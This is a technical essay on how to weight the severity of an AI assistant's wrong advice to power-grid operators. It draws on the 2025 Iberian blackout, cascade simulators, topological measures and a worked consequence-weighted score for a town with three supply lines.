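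High voltage caused the 2025 Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, gives the sequence of disconnections. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected. Another 727 MW followed 19 seconds later, and 928 MW one second after that. Generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so the voltage rose as they disconnected, and the higher voltage disconnected more of them. By 12:33:21, all the AC lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

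A DC cascade simulator that started from the same loss of 355 MW would have replaced the missing generation and looked for overloaded lines. ENTSO-E lists lightly loaded lines, which raise voltage, among the causes of the cascade. The simulator would therefore probably have found nothing to trip and recorded no load shed, although the actual figure was more than 31,000 MW.

A thermal model would also have misled operators, because it treats lower line loading as safer. On that day, lower loading made the voltage problem worse. Earlier that morning, operators had damped power oscillations between regions with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Automatic load shedding, the standard last defence against a shortage of generation, operated but couldn't stop the collapse. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which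 two Spanish power companies sponsored, adds that this kind of load shedding can sometimes make high voltage worse. An AI assistant's advice to relieve lines or shed load would have sounded sensible and scored well on a measure based on overloads.

More detailed simulators would not necessarily have done better. Cetinay and colleagues' AC simulator calculates voltages but trips lines only for excess flow. COSMIC sheds load when voltage is too low, but Song and colleagues list no relay in it that disconnects a generator when voltage is too high. Dai and colleagues' dynamic simulator covers overloads, frequency and generators that fall out of step, but not voltage instability, which they mention as a possible addition. Each simulator could calculate the relevant quantity or be extended to do so, but someone would first have to think of the mechanism and supply the settings.

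Those settings may be wrong. *The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, states that the operator's daily calculations always assumed that generators would meet their legal obligations. It blames some plants for disconnecting incorrectly and others for failing to control voltage as the rules required. ENTSO-E's panel, which does not assign liability, also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs. Even a perfect simulator would therefore have misrepresented the grid if it had used the official settings.

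A severity scale can also miss a danger because of its thresholds. According to a blog post that reprints part of the panel's report, *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that helped cause the blackout did not count as one.

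The Iberian blackout was not a freak event. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia. The Iberian case also makes the complete blackouts in COSMIC's simulations seem less likely to be numerical artifacts. In the panel's sequence, the first 355 MW to disconnect was about 1.4% of Spain's demand, and the rest of the system collapsed within about 90 seconds.

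### Faster and probabilistic methods

A utility that wanted severity weights for thousands of advisory errors, each in many operating states, would need faster simulations than COSMIC can provide. One approach is to train a neural network on simulated cascades. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) trains one on AC cascades in 24-bus and 118-bus test grids at widely varying levels of demand. Such a network can screen many cases quickly, but it learns the simulator's behaviour, including how it treats cases where the power flow diverges. In this paper, the simulator ends a cascade when that happens or when no more lines trip.

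*Flipping the Coins* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulator and trains a neural network inside it to estimate the lines' true ratings. Training is difficult because a small change in a rating usually has no effect, until it makes a line trip and the outcome changes abruptly. Their method, Eventflip, takes a line close to its threshold, reruns the simulation with that line's trip reversed, and measures the difference. On the 118-bus grid, the average error in load shed was 0.63% of total demand, compared with 1.03% for the best competing method. Eventflip reproduced 71% of the line trips, so it estimated the megawatts lost more accurately than the trips that caused the loss. The reference cascades were also simulated, with lines tripping only when their flow exceeded their rating.

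*Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (Nazari and Varmazyari, 2026) adds probabilities to a DC cascade simulation on the 39-bus grid. The more overloaded a line is, the more likely it is to trip next. The simulator follows many possible routes from the same first outage. Its risk index is the one used in risk-based security assessment, the sum of probability times severity, with severity measured as load shed.

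After a single outage, the grid lost demand gradually in some simulated cascades and lost a lot at once in others, when it split. One deterministic run would have produced only one of these cascades.

The index has several limitations. Nazari and Varmazyari rescale the overloaded lines' trip probabilities to add up to 1, so one of those lines always trips next, and a cascade can't stop because a slightly overloaded line happens to hold. The simulator also removes some demand whenever lines are heavily stressed, using a formula whose strength the researchers chose. The index is an average, so heavy tails weaken it as they would any average, and the authors suggest adding conditional value at risk later. They leave voltage collapse to future work.

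### What a severity weight can claim

With disagreements this large, no simulator can support a severity weight as precise as "1,347 MW." The table shows invented results for three advisory errors, in megawatts of demand lost.

| Error | DC | AC | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong line opened | 300 | 900 | 4,000 (did not solve) |
| Capacitor left off | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong plant redispatched | 600 | 500 | 700 |

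The three results for the redispatch error are close together, so an engineer could reasonably call the loss "several hundred megawatts". For the wrong line, an honest report would give a range from 300 to 4,000 MW and note that the top figure comes from a failed calculation. Averaging the three results to get 1,733 MW would hide the disagreement, and most of that average would come from the failed calculation.

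Ranks are more reliable than megawatts, but only where the simulators agree on them. In every column, opening the wrong line is at least 60 times as bad as leaving the capacitor off. In two columns it is also worse than redispatching the wrong plant, but in the third it is less harmful, so those two errors should share a rank until there is better evidence.

The number of operating states matters as much as the number of simulators. If the 4,000 MW loss happens in one state out of 500, the weight should include that frequency, because a single average would make the error look like a routine loss of 8 MW. Duration also matters, since losing 100 MW for 16 hours is much worse than losing it for ten minutes, but most of these simulators stop before restoration begins.

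Simulators that all lack the same mechanism can agree and still be wrong. Each weight therefore needs a label stating what the simulation could trip, such as "line overloads only". A DC simulator will return 0 MW for an assistant's bad advice about reactors or generator voltage settings, however dangerous that advice is. The engineer should record this result as "not assessed", because a zero would count the advice as harmless.

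## Why a map of the network does not give severity

Researchers have mostly found weak agreement between how central a component is on a map of the grid and its importance in simulated flows and blackouts. Weighting advisory errors by centrality would avoid the need for cascade simulators, which are slow, require data that utilities seldom publish, and give conflicting results for large blackouts. But it would count wrongly advising an operator to open a line in the middle of the network more heavily than the same mistake about a line at the edge, based only on the lines' positions.

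### Degree, betweenness and connectivity loss

A topological measure is a number computed only from which components connect to which. The simplest is degree, the number of lines that meet at a bus. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other pairs of buses that pass through a given bus or line. The shortest path is usually the one with the fewest lines. Connectivity loss measures how far a failure cuts substations off from generators:

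C = 1 − average over substations of (generators still reachable / all generators)

Suppose a grid has four generators and ten substations, and a failure leaves two of the substations connected to only one generator each. The average share of generators still connected to a substation is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.85, so C is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. C would be the same whether those two substations served a village or a city, and whether or not the one generator could supply them.

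These measures need only a list of connections, which is easy to get. They don't require line ratings, demand or generator output, and the results stay valid until somebody switches a line. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues, 2013) compared the speed of several methods on a 24-bus public test grid. The simplest measures took 0.1 seconds per failure scenario, while AC calculations averaged 3.5 seconds when buses failed and 10.8 seconds when lines failed. The researchers expect the gap to widen on larger grids. Someone without a simulator could use a topological measure to weight thousands of errors in minutes.

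### Where the power goes instead

Suppose three routes carry power from a generating station to a city, and the one carrying 100 MW fails. One remaining route is a single line with a reactance of 4. The other is a long detour of five lines with a total reactance of 1. Power divides in inverse proportion to reactance, so the detour picks up 80 MW and the single line 20 MW. A model that moved the lost flow to the shortest remaining path would put all 100 MW on the single line.

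Many topological models of cascades make a similar mistake by passing a failed bus's load to the buses next to it. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) give a small counterexample in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* The power from a failed bus moves to a different route, and one of the bus's neighbours ends up carrying nothing.

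Measuring paths by reactance instead of by number of lines would help with this, but it still leaves out where power enters and leaves the grid and how much each line can carry. In the triangular grid of buses A, B and C, suppose A generates 60 MW, B generates 30 MW, and customers at C use all 90 MW. The line from A to C is rated at 50 MW, and the other two at 100 MW each.

| Line lost | Its flow before | Result |
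|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 MW | 60 MW on the direct line, 120% of its rating |
| B to C | 40 MW | 90 MW on the direct line, 180% of its rating |
| A to C (direct) | 50 MW | 90 MW on the line from B to C, no overload |

The three lines have the same reactance and equivalent positions on the map. Each joins two buses of degree two, all three have the same betweenness, and losing any one causes no connectivity loss. Any weight based on the map would therefore be the same for all three. The flow on each line is also a poor guide here, because the line carrying the most power is the only one the grid can lose safely.

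### Map measures against simulated blackouts

Hines and colleagues tested the shortcut on the IEEE 300-bus test grid and on models of 40 control areas in eastern North America, with the locations removed. They simulated the failure of up to ten buses, one after another, in five orders. They compared connectivity loss with the demand lost in a DC cascade simulation. The table gives the correlations for the 40 areas.

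| Order in which buses failed | Correlation with blackout size |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.210 |
| Highest degree first | 0.621 |
| Most power carried first | 0.551 |
| Least power carried first | 0.288 |
| Highest betweenness first | 0.138 |
| All simulations | 0.477 |

A correlation of 0.477 means that connectivity loss accounts for only about 23% of the variation in blackout size. The measure also leaves out cascades, so it predicts roughly the smallest blackout that could result from a failure. Many failures with a connectivity loss under 10% led to very large blackouts. Weighting by connectivity loss would have given a low weight to an advisory error that set off one of these cascades.

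Averaged over many simulations, the topological measures and the blackout sizes followed similar trends, but the most damaging order of bus failures depended on the measure. Failures ordered by betweenness did the most damage when measured by average path length between buses, those ordered by degree when measured by connectivity loss, and those ordered by power carried when measured by simulated blackout size. An earlier topological study had argued that failures at buses carrying little power could cause disproportionately large blackouts. In these simulations, ten such failures cut off an average of 5% of demand, compared with 20% for ten random failures, though the two studies defined the power carried by a bus differently.

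Losing ten whole buses is far worse than most advisory errors, which are more likely to concern a single line. *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* comes closer to that case by removing one line at a time from a 39-bus test grid. It measures paths by reactance and ranks the outages by how much they change the centrality of the buses, using betweenness and two related measures. Over eight operating states, the rank correlations with flow-based severity were only 0.20 to 0.32, compared with 0.81 for a ranking by the DC flow on each line.

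That study measures severity with the performance index with squared terms, which can mask overloads, so 0.81 is not quite a correlation with danger. But the large gap suggests that the flows are most of what the map lacks, and that measuring paths by reactance doesn't make up for them.

### Cascades that jump across the map

In a cascade, the next line to fail may be nowhere near the last one. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, point to the blackout in the western United States in July 1996, when successive failures were several times hundreds of kilometres apart. They therefore drew a different kind of map, called an influence graph. Each point on it is a line of the real grid, and an arrow from line i to line j has a strength equal to the probability that j trips in the next round after i has tripped:

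h = 1 − e^(−λg)

λ is the average number of lines that trip in the round after i, and g is the chance that any given one of them is j. If two lines trip next on average and each has an even chance of being j, h is about 0.63.

Estimates of λ and g come from counting line trips in many simulated cascades. In a six-bus example with nine lines, losing one line led to an average of 3.78 further trips in the next round, while losing any of the other eight led to fewer than one. That line never tripped as a result of another failure. The damage a line's loss causes is therefore separate from the line's chance of failing during a cascade. Bad advice to open a line starts the sequence, so its severity weight depends on the damage.

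Hines, Dobson and Rezaei simulated all 4.2 million double outages on a Polish test grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. Only 3,170 of them caused any further failure. They then used the influence graph to estimate how much each component contributed to the spread of cascades, and for 83% of components the contribution was practically zero. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.2 with the classic performance index, so even a measure that uses flows and ratings can miss how a cascade develops after the first round of failures.

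The researchers also tested the two rankings by doubling the capacity of the top ten components in each and rerunning 614 of the worst double outages. The average demand lost fell from 5,910 MW to 3,682 MW with the performance index's top ten upgraded, and to 1,324 MW with the influence graph's. The influence graph had an advantage because the researchers built it from cascades in the same simulator.

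Real outage records also include lines that failed together but are not neighbours on the map. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) uses 14 years of records from a large North American utility, with 9,741 line outages grouped into 6,687 cascades. About 20% of the combinations of lines that went out within the same minute consisted of lines with no bus in common.

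These arrows can reflect bad weather as well as redirected power, and they average over 14 years of operating states. The study counts a cascade's size in rounds of failures, so the arrows don't measure megawatts either. An influence graph like this is useful for deciding which lines to upgrade, but it wouldn't show how much harm a wrong switching action would do this evening.

A better measure of distance, called *rerouting distance*, recovers some of the pattern. It is the length of the shortest path that starts at one end of the failed line, crosses the line of interest and finishes at the failed line's other end. *Non-Local Impact of Link Failures in Linear Flow Networks* (2018) proposes it because ordinary distance on the map poorly predicts where flow goes in irregular networks. *Topological theory of resilience and failure spreading in flow networks* (2020) reports that line outage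 distribution factors shrink exponentially as rerouting distance grows, including on the 118-bus test grid. An engineer could use this to guess which lines will pick up the flow, but not whether they will overload.

### Taking part in a cascade and causing a large one

Some of the evidence for betweenness concerns which lines fail during a cascade, and is easily mistaken for evidence about severity. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) tests both questions on PowerGraph, a public dataset of cascades on four grids. The paper is mainly about faults in wireless networks, and the grid analysis is in an appendix.

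They used the AUC to test whether betweenness identifies the lines that take part in cascades. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen line that takes part ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For severity, they calculated the rank correlation between the betweenness of the first line to trip and the demand lost.

| Grid | AUC for taking part | Correlation with demand lost |
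|---|---|---|
| IEEE 118-bus | 0.713 | −0.098 |
| IEEE 39-bus | 0.699 | +0.139 |
| IEEE 24-bus | 0.622 | +0.205 |
| Model of the UK network | 0.586 | +0.293 |

Betweenness was moderately useful for finding participating lines on the three IEEE grids, and little better than guessing on the densely meshed UK model. It barely predicted demand lost on any of the four. The two columns rank the grids in opposite orders, and on the grid where betweenness was best at finding participants, its correlation with severity was slightly negative. Four grids are too few to call that a pattern, but the table does not support using betweenness as a severity weight.

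Machine-learning rankings do better than betweenness, but they also mostly measure participation. In *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, Zhou, Li and Lu (2026) trained a neural network on simulated cascades from three European grid models, then applied it to six more, three of which were later versions of the same grids. For comparison, they ranked the lines by electrical betweenness (the share of power each line carries under a standard pattern of supply and demand) and by a version of PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages.

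Each line's vulnerability score came from its failures in 1,000 other simulated cascades. The top tenth of lines had an average score of 0.441 in the learned ranking, 0.215 in the ranking by electrical betweenness and 0.185 in the ranking by PageRank. The more vulnerable lines appeared on average 36.1% of the way down the learned ranking, but 49.1% and 51.5% of the way down the other two, about where a random ordering would put them.

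This result counts against electrical betweenness, but the learned ranking doesn't rely on the map alone. To rank the lines of a new grid, the model needs a sample of simulated cascades from that grid, and the main results use 100 cascades. It would be fairer to compare the learned ranking with a simple count of which lines failed most often in those 100 cascades, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The paper's scores also don't include megawatts lost.

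*Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) compares the value of flows and maps more directly. Biswas and Naeini trained models to predict, from the first four steps of a cascade, roughly what share of lines would eventually fail. A language model that received only the flow on each line scored 0.90 on the 118-bus grid and 0.85 on the 300-bus grid, where 1 is perfect. Adding summary figures on the network's structure and stress raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.88. Adding a full list of which lines touch each other did not raise them further.

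The map was more useful to a neural network designed for graphs, which also received the flows. It scored 0.90 on the larger grid. But when the researchers trained it on the smaller grid and tested it on the larger one, its accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the language model given only the flows. None of these models could weight a piece of advice before anyone acted on it, because they require the first four steps of the cascade as input.

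### Adding demand and capacity

Simple measures work much better when they include some physical data. LaRocca and colleagues compared nine measures with the amount of demand that had to be cut in an AC calculation of the 24-bus grid, which has a peak demand of 2,850 MW. They removed buses one at a time in 1,000 random orders, then did the same with lines.

Two of the simple measures came much closer to the AC results than the purely topological ones. *Power connection loss* adds up the demand at every bus that no longer has a path to a source of power. *Power not supplied* also accounts for generator capacity. It starts at one generator, supplies the buses it can reach until the capacity runs out, and then moves to the next generator. Neither measure calculates how power divides among the lines. Weighting paths by impedance did not improve on a standard topological measure, just as including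 reactance did little to improve centrality on the 39-bus grid.

Combining several measures helped further. With a single bus out, a combination of topological and capacity measures brought the prediction error close to zero. This supports using simple methods when a rough estimate over many failures is enough.

LaRocca and colleagues found that some measures captured the average result well but could be far off in a single scenario. This weakens the case for using them as severity weights, because an advisory error is a single scenario. Connectivity loss usually overestimated the harm, while the two better measures nearly always underestimated it. The comparison also favored simple measures, because the AC calculation cut as little demand as possible, didn't simulate cascades, and let voltages fall to 70% of normal.

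These measures can miss a blackout in the town with three supply lines. At 240 MW of demand, opening one line by mistake overloads the other two and can black out the town. With that line open, every customer still has a path to a generator, so power connection loss is zero. Power not supplied is calculated without line ratings, so it is also zero if the generators have enough capacity.

### What a map can establish

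Topology determines whether an outage splits the grid. *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* uses a connectivity check to find that 11 of the 46 single outages on the 39-bus grid do so. If the separated part has customers but no generators, all their demand is lost, regardless of which simulator an engineer uses. But if both parts have enough generation, all customers may keep their power.

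A map can also show where the effects of an outage will stop. In *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part II*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2020) divide a grid into blocks and explain that if an outage doesn't split the grid, later line failures stay within the original block. An outage that does split the grid typically changes the flow on every remaining line. Simulations on the 118-bus grid showed the predicted pattern even with AC power flow. But *Mixed-integer linear programming approaches for tree partitioning of power networks* (2021) points out that most grids are so meshed that they have no useful divisions of this kind.

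Topology is therefore a reasonable first check for isolated demand. Dropping every outage with low centrality would be risky, because correlations of 0.20 to 0.32 are weak enough that dangerous cases could rank near the bottom of the list. There is also little need to drop them, since anyone who has the data can run flow-based screening quickly. The complete 39-bus study, with eight operating states and hundreds of double outages, took less than a minute on an ordinary workstation.

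### The same map at different hours

Even a perfect topological measure would give a component the same weight whatever the operating state. In *Cascading Failure Mitigation via Transmission Switching* (2018), the 118-bus grid was under more stress at 106% of peak load than at 110%. The extra demand was concentrated at a few buses in the 106% case and spread evenly in the 110% case.

Higher demand doesn't always mean higher severity either. *A Topological Investigation of Phase Transitions of Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2014) found that the share of demand still served after a cascade on the 118-bus grid sometimes rose as loading increased. In *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014), the risk of very large blackouts peaked at about 70% load. Above that level, the program that scheduled the generators used more local plants and sent less power over long distances.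 With a more expensive scheduling method, the risk was much lower and no longer peaked at an intermediate load.

If demand at C and the output of both plants in the triangular grid fall by half, losing the line from B to C leaves 45 MW on the direct line, within its 50 MW rating. None of the three outages now causes an overload, though the degree, betweenness and connectivity loss are the same as before.

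## A consequence-weighted score, defined and worked through

The weight of an advisory error has to depend on the grid's operating state and on what the operator does after reading the answer. The score below combines these two factors with the N-1 test and the calculation of load shed. It is not an established standard, and several of the choices in it could reasonably be made differently.

### The formula

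For each wrong answer, an engineer calculates

W = Σ q(x) × a(x) × [L_wrong(x) − L_right(x)]

The sum runs over operating states x. The share q(x) is the fraction of all instances of the question that operators ask in state x. The probability that the operator acts on the wrong answer and nobody catches the mistake in time is a(x). L_wrong(x) is the expected loss of demand, in megawatts, if the operator acts on the wrong answer, and L_right(x) is the expected loss if the operator acts on a correct one. Each expected loss is a probability-weighted average over everything that might fail in the meantime, including the case where nothing fails.

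Because a(x) is largely unmeasured in control rooms, it makes sense to publish the weight with a(x) set to 1. The weight then measures the harm the answer does if somebody acts on it. Each utility can substitute its own estimates of a(x), which will probably be lower for switching advice than for advice to do nothing.

Subtracting L_right(x) removes the harm that would have happened anyway, an idea nuclear regulation has used for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) grades a plant's mistakes by how much they raise the yearly frequency of core damage above the plant's normal level. An increase of up to one in a million is green, and one above one in 10,000 is red, with white and yellow between them. The grade applies to the mistake, such as an inadequate maintenance procedure, rather than to the broken pump that resulted from it. Similarly,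 W applies to the wrong sentence rather than to the line that later overloads.

An assistant's errors can also be scored against inaction instead of a correct answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested medical advice from AI systems and included an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing. That adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the main models tested. Comparing an assistant with inaction helps a utility decide whether to have one at all. It is less useful for weighting a particular error, because wrongly telling an operator that all is well would score zero whenever the operator would have done nothing anyway. More than 80% of the severe errors in the study were omissions, so a score that doesn't count harm from inaction could miss most of the danger.

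### Four wrong answers about one town

The town with three supply lines, each rated at 100 MW, is simple enough to score by hand. It also has a 40 MW generator, which is off unless somebody starts it. A crew wants to work on one of the lines for eight hours.

The calculation assumes that each line in service has a probability of 0.001 of failing during the job, independently of the others, which is about what one failure a year would imply. It also assumes that any line loaded above its rating trips at once and that nobody intervenes. If the town loses all its lines, the generator keeps 40 MW of demand supplied, provided it is already running. A real study would take the failure rates from outage records. PSERC describes a tool that does this and, where an area has too few records, supplements them statistically with data from other regions.

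The operator asks whether the crew can start, and the assistant replies, "A line can be taken out now." At 195 MW of demand, this is wrong, because if either remaining line fails, the last one overloads and trips. The chance that at least one of two lines fails is

1 − 0.999² = 0.001999

so the expected loss is 0.001999 × 195 = 0.3898 MW. If the assistant had correctly said no, all three lines would have stayed in service, and the town would have gone dark only if at least two of them failed. The probability of that is about 0.000003, which gives an expected loss of 0.0006 MW. The wrong answer adds the difference, 0.389 MW.

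At 240 MW, opening a line overloads the other two, so both trip and the town is certain to lose all 240 MW. If the assistant had said no, any single line failure would still have caused the same blackout. The chance of at least one failure among three lines is 0.002997, so the expected loss after a correct "no" is 0.719 MW. The wrong answer therefore adds 239.28 MW to the expected loss.

At 90 MW, the same sentence is correct, and the expected loss with one line out is only 0.00009 MW.

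Suppose instead that the operator asks at 240 MW whether any single failure would cause an overload, and the assistant replies, "No contingency causes overload." This is a false-safe error. Given the correct answer, the operator would have started the generator, leaving 200 MW for the lines to carry. If one line then failed, the other two would carry exactly 100 MW each and stay in service. The expected loss would have been 0.0006 MW. Without the generator, the expected loss is 0.719 MW, so the avoidable part is about 0.72 MW.

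Another wrong answer gives the right rule but the wrong standard number. The operator still assesses the grid every 30 minutes, and the flows don't change, so the error adds nothing to the score.

The last one is a false alarm. At 195 MW, the assistant warns that losing one line would overload the others, and the operator starts the generator. Running it reduces the expected loss by about 0.0001 MW but burns fuel for eight hours. If the generator costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than power from the lines, the needless 320 MWh add $16,000 in cost.

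| Wrong answer | Demand | Expected loss if acted on | Expected loss with correct answer | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A line can be taken out now" | 195 MW | 0.390 MW | 0.001 MW | 0.39 MW |
| "A line can be taken out now" | 240 MW | 240 MW | 0.719 MW | 239.28 MW |
| "No contingency causes overload" | 240 MW | 0.719 MW | 0.001 MW | 0.72 MW |
| Wrong standard number | Any | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |
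| False alarm | 195 MW | 0.000 MW | 0.001 MW | About 0, plus $16,000 of fuel |

The 239.28 MW is measured against a bare "no", which keeps the line in service but leaves the operator unaware that the town is already insecure. Measured against a fuller answer, "no, and start the generator", the error adds 240.00 MW. The 0.72 MW difference equals the weight of the false-safe error because both that error and the bare "no" leave the operator unaware of the same danger. Whoever writes the test has to decide how much unrequested information a correct answer should include.

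To turn these figures into one weight for "A line can be taken out now", the engineer averages over the states in which operators ask. Suppose they ask at 90 MW 70% of the time, at 195 MW 25% of the time and at 240 MW the other 5%. If the operator always acts on the answer and nobody catches it, the average is

0.25 × 0.389 + 0.05 × 239.28 = 12.06 MW

More than 99% of the 12.06 MW average comes from the 5% of cases at 240 MW. Under the invented rates used earlier, operators act on a wrong answer and checks fail 4% of the time on quiet days and 18% of the time when the grid is vulnerable. If only the 240 MW state counts as vulnerable, including these rates reduces the average to 2.16 MW. a(x) belongs inside the sum because multiplying 12.06 MW by the overall average of a(x), 4.7%, would give only 0.57 MW.

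Catching the error late can also help in one of the two states. At 195 MW, if the operator closes the line again after five minutes, the added loss falls from 0.39 to about 0.004 MW. At 240 MW, late correction doesn't help because the lines have already tripped by then. The NRC makes a similar adjustment by counting how long a plant's equipment was unable to function.

### The same answers marked as text

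Marking against an answer key would count each of the table's five rows as one error. A text-based severity scale would separate them, but not in a useful order. On the scale Wang uses for general knowledge, errors that substantially mislead a reader get 2.5 to 3 and fabrications get 3.5 to 4. The middle column gives the grades a marker would probably choose, assuming the standard number doesn't match any real standard.

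| Wrong answer | Probable grade from the wording | Added loss if acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Invented standard number | 3.5–4 | 0 |
| "A line can be taken out now", 240 MW | 2.5–3 | 239.28 MW |
| "A line can be taken out now", 195 MW | 2.5–3 | 0.39 MW |
| "No contingency causes overload", 240 MW | 2.5–3 | 0.72 MW |
| False alarm, 195 MW | 2.5–3 | About 0, plus fuel |

The harmless error ranks highest, and the other four tie, although one of them adds more than 300 times the expected loss of any other. This could affect the choice between two assistants. Suppose one cites 20 wrong standard numbers in 1,000 answers, and another makes a single mistake that blacks out a town, telling an operator at 240 MW to take a line out of service. The second assistant is 20 times better by error count, even though only it causes a blackout.

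Some recent tests give each error a different weight. For *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 questions from existing tests and asked language models to judge, four questions at a time, where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences. They used these choices to calculate a weight for every question. To check the weights, they had 25 people judge 1,500 of the questions. The people's ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking, which is good agreement for a notion as vague as consequence.

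But the penalty is set per question, so every wrong answer to a question gets the same penalty. The two wrong loadings in the Cascadia example, one too high and one falsely reassuring, would be penalized equally. The judges also see only the text of the question, so if it doesn't state the town's demand, they can't tell a 0.39 MW error from a 239 MW one.

### Megawatts, people and hours

Megawatts of lost demand are a convenient measure because simulators produce them directly, but they give little information about who loses power. A hundred megawatts might supply one aluminium smelter or tens of thousands of homes, and a hospital adds very little to the total. Counting the people who lose power instead would give the smelter almost no weight.

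Measuring a loss in megawatt-hours accounts for how long it lasts. If restoring the town takes four hours, the loss of 240 MW becomes 960 MWh, and a loss half as large that lasts a day counts as three times as bad. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, measured real outages at five US utilities by the total hours that customers went without power, then multiplied those hours by an average cost, which ranged from $228 to $370 per customer-hour. Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2016), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, instead give each load its own price per megawatt-hour, so a megawatt-hour lost at a hospital can cost more than one lost at a warehouse.

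No unit of lost supply covers every harm. Stewart and colleagues list safety, damage to equipment and loss of data alongside the size and duration of an outage. They also cite California, where utilities deliberately cut power in dry, windy weather to keep their lines from starting wildfires. If the score counted only megawatts lost, advice to make these cuts would count as a serious error. Some wrong advice could also kill people. Converting deaths into megawatts would obscure that harm, so it is better to record it separately.

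The false alarm can be compared with the other errors if all of them are measured in money. Suppose each megawatt-hour not supplied costs $10,000 and every outage lasts four hours. The comparison below leaves out the cost of postponing the crew's work.

| Wrong answer | Cost of added outages | Change in fuel cost | Net expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A line can be taken out now", 240 MW | $9.57 million | 0 | $9.57 million |
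| False alarm, 195 MW | About 0 | +$16,000 | $16,000 |
| "A line can be taken out now", 195 MW | $15,600 | 0 | $15,600 |
| "No contingency causes overload", 240 MW | $28,700 | −$16,000 | $12,700 |
| Wrong standard number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This order is uncomfortable because the false alarm now costs slightly more than the false-safe error, which leaves the town one failure away from a blackout. The false-safe error looks milder still because it saved the fuel that the correct answer would have used. If a lost megawatt-hour cost less than about $5,600, the false-safe answer would be cheaper on average than the correct one, and the score would count it as an improvement. Few operators would accept that trade, and the N-1 rule doesn't allow it.

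### An average, a tail or a limit

The problem is ranking by the average alone, which can score a small chance of blacking out the whole town the same as a modest fuel bill. A grid operator's job is largely to avoid taking that risk to save fuel. Two other measures of the same outcomes put more weight on the worst ones. The first is the tail average, or conditional value at risk, here taken over the worst 0.1% of outcomes. The second is the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold, here 100 MW.

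| Situation | Average loss | Average of the worst 0.1% | Chance of losing over 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "no" at 195 MW | 0.0006 MW | 0.6 MW | 3 in a million |
| Line taken out at 195 MW | 0.39 MW | 195 MW | 1 in 500 |
| False-safe error at 240 MW | 0.72 MW | 240 MW | 1 in 334 |
| Line taken out at 240 MW | 240 MW | 240 MW | Certain |

The tail average clearly separates the correct answer from the errors, but it is 240 MW for both a blackout with a probability of 1 in 334 and one that is certain. Widening the tail to the worst 5% separates these two cases, but the three uncertain cases then score 20 times their ordinary averages, so they rank as they do in the first column.

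Ahmad and Dobson's more basic objection to tail averages is that the data can't support them. They fitted a power law to the most expensive outages at each of the five utilities. The exponent was clearly below 1 for three utilities and about 1 for a fourth. With exponents that low, only a ceiling on losses keeps the average finite. The fifth utility's exponent was between 1 and 2, a range in which estimates of the average still converge very slowly.

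Ahmad and Dobson also tried a cap equal to a total blackout lasting a month. This made the average finite but barely easier to estimate. At four of the utilities, they would have needed data on at least a hundred times as many outages to estimate the average as accurately as the measure they propose instead.

The measure combines the average logarithm of cost across large events with how often those events happen. At one utility, events above the threshold of $2.40 per customer occurred about 35 times a year. Their average logarithm was 0.96, which corresponds to about $9 per customer. Using logarithms keeps the worst event, which cost $3,523, from dominating the average.

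This stability has a drawback for weighting advice. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 MW counts as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000 MW, although the harms are clearly unequal. The logarithmic average is probably most useful alongside the ordinary one, especially when a cascade simulator has produced a few enormous losses. These utilities also run local distribution networks, so the tail for advisory errors on a transmission grid could be heavier or lighter.

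A low cap on losses would also steady the average. Capping every loss at 100 MW would cut the weight of the worst error from about 239 MW to 100 MW, but it would count a town's blackout the same as a country's. The only cap that needs no justification is the physical limit, which is the total demand in the area the simulator covers. Each added loss should also have a floor of zero. A wrong answer that happens to make the grid safer has a negative added loss, and without the floor, these lucky mistakes could cancel dangerous ones.

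A threshold on each loss needs the same care. *Quantifying the Influence of Component Failure Probability on Cascading Blackout Risk* (2017) defines a version of blackout risk that leaves out any load shed below a chosen level. If that level were 200 MW, taking out a line when demand is 195 MW would count as zero risk, even though it could black out the entire town.

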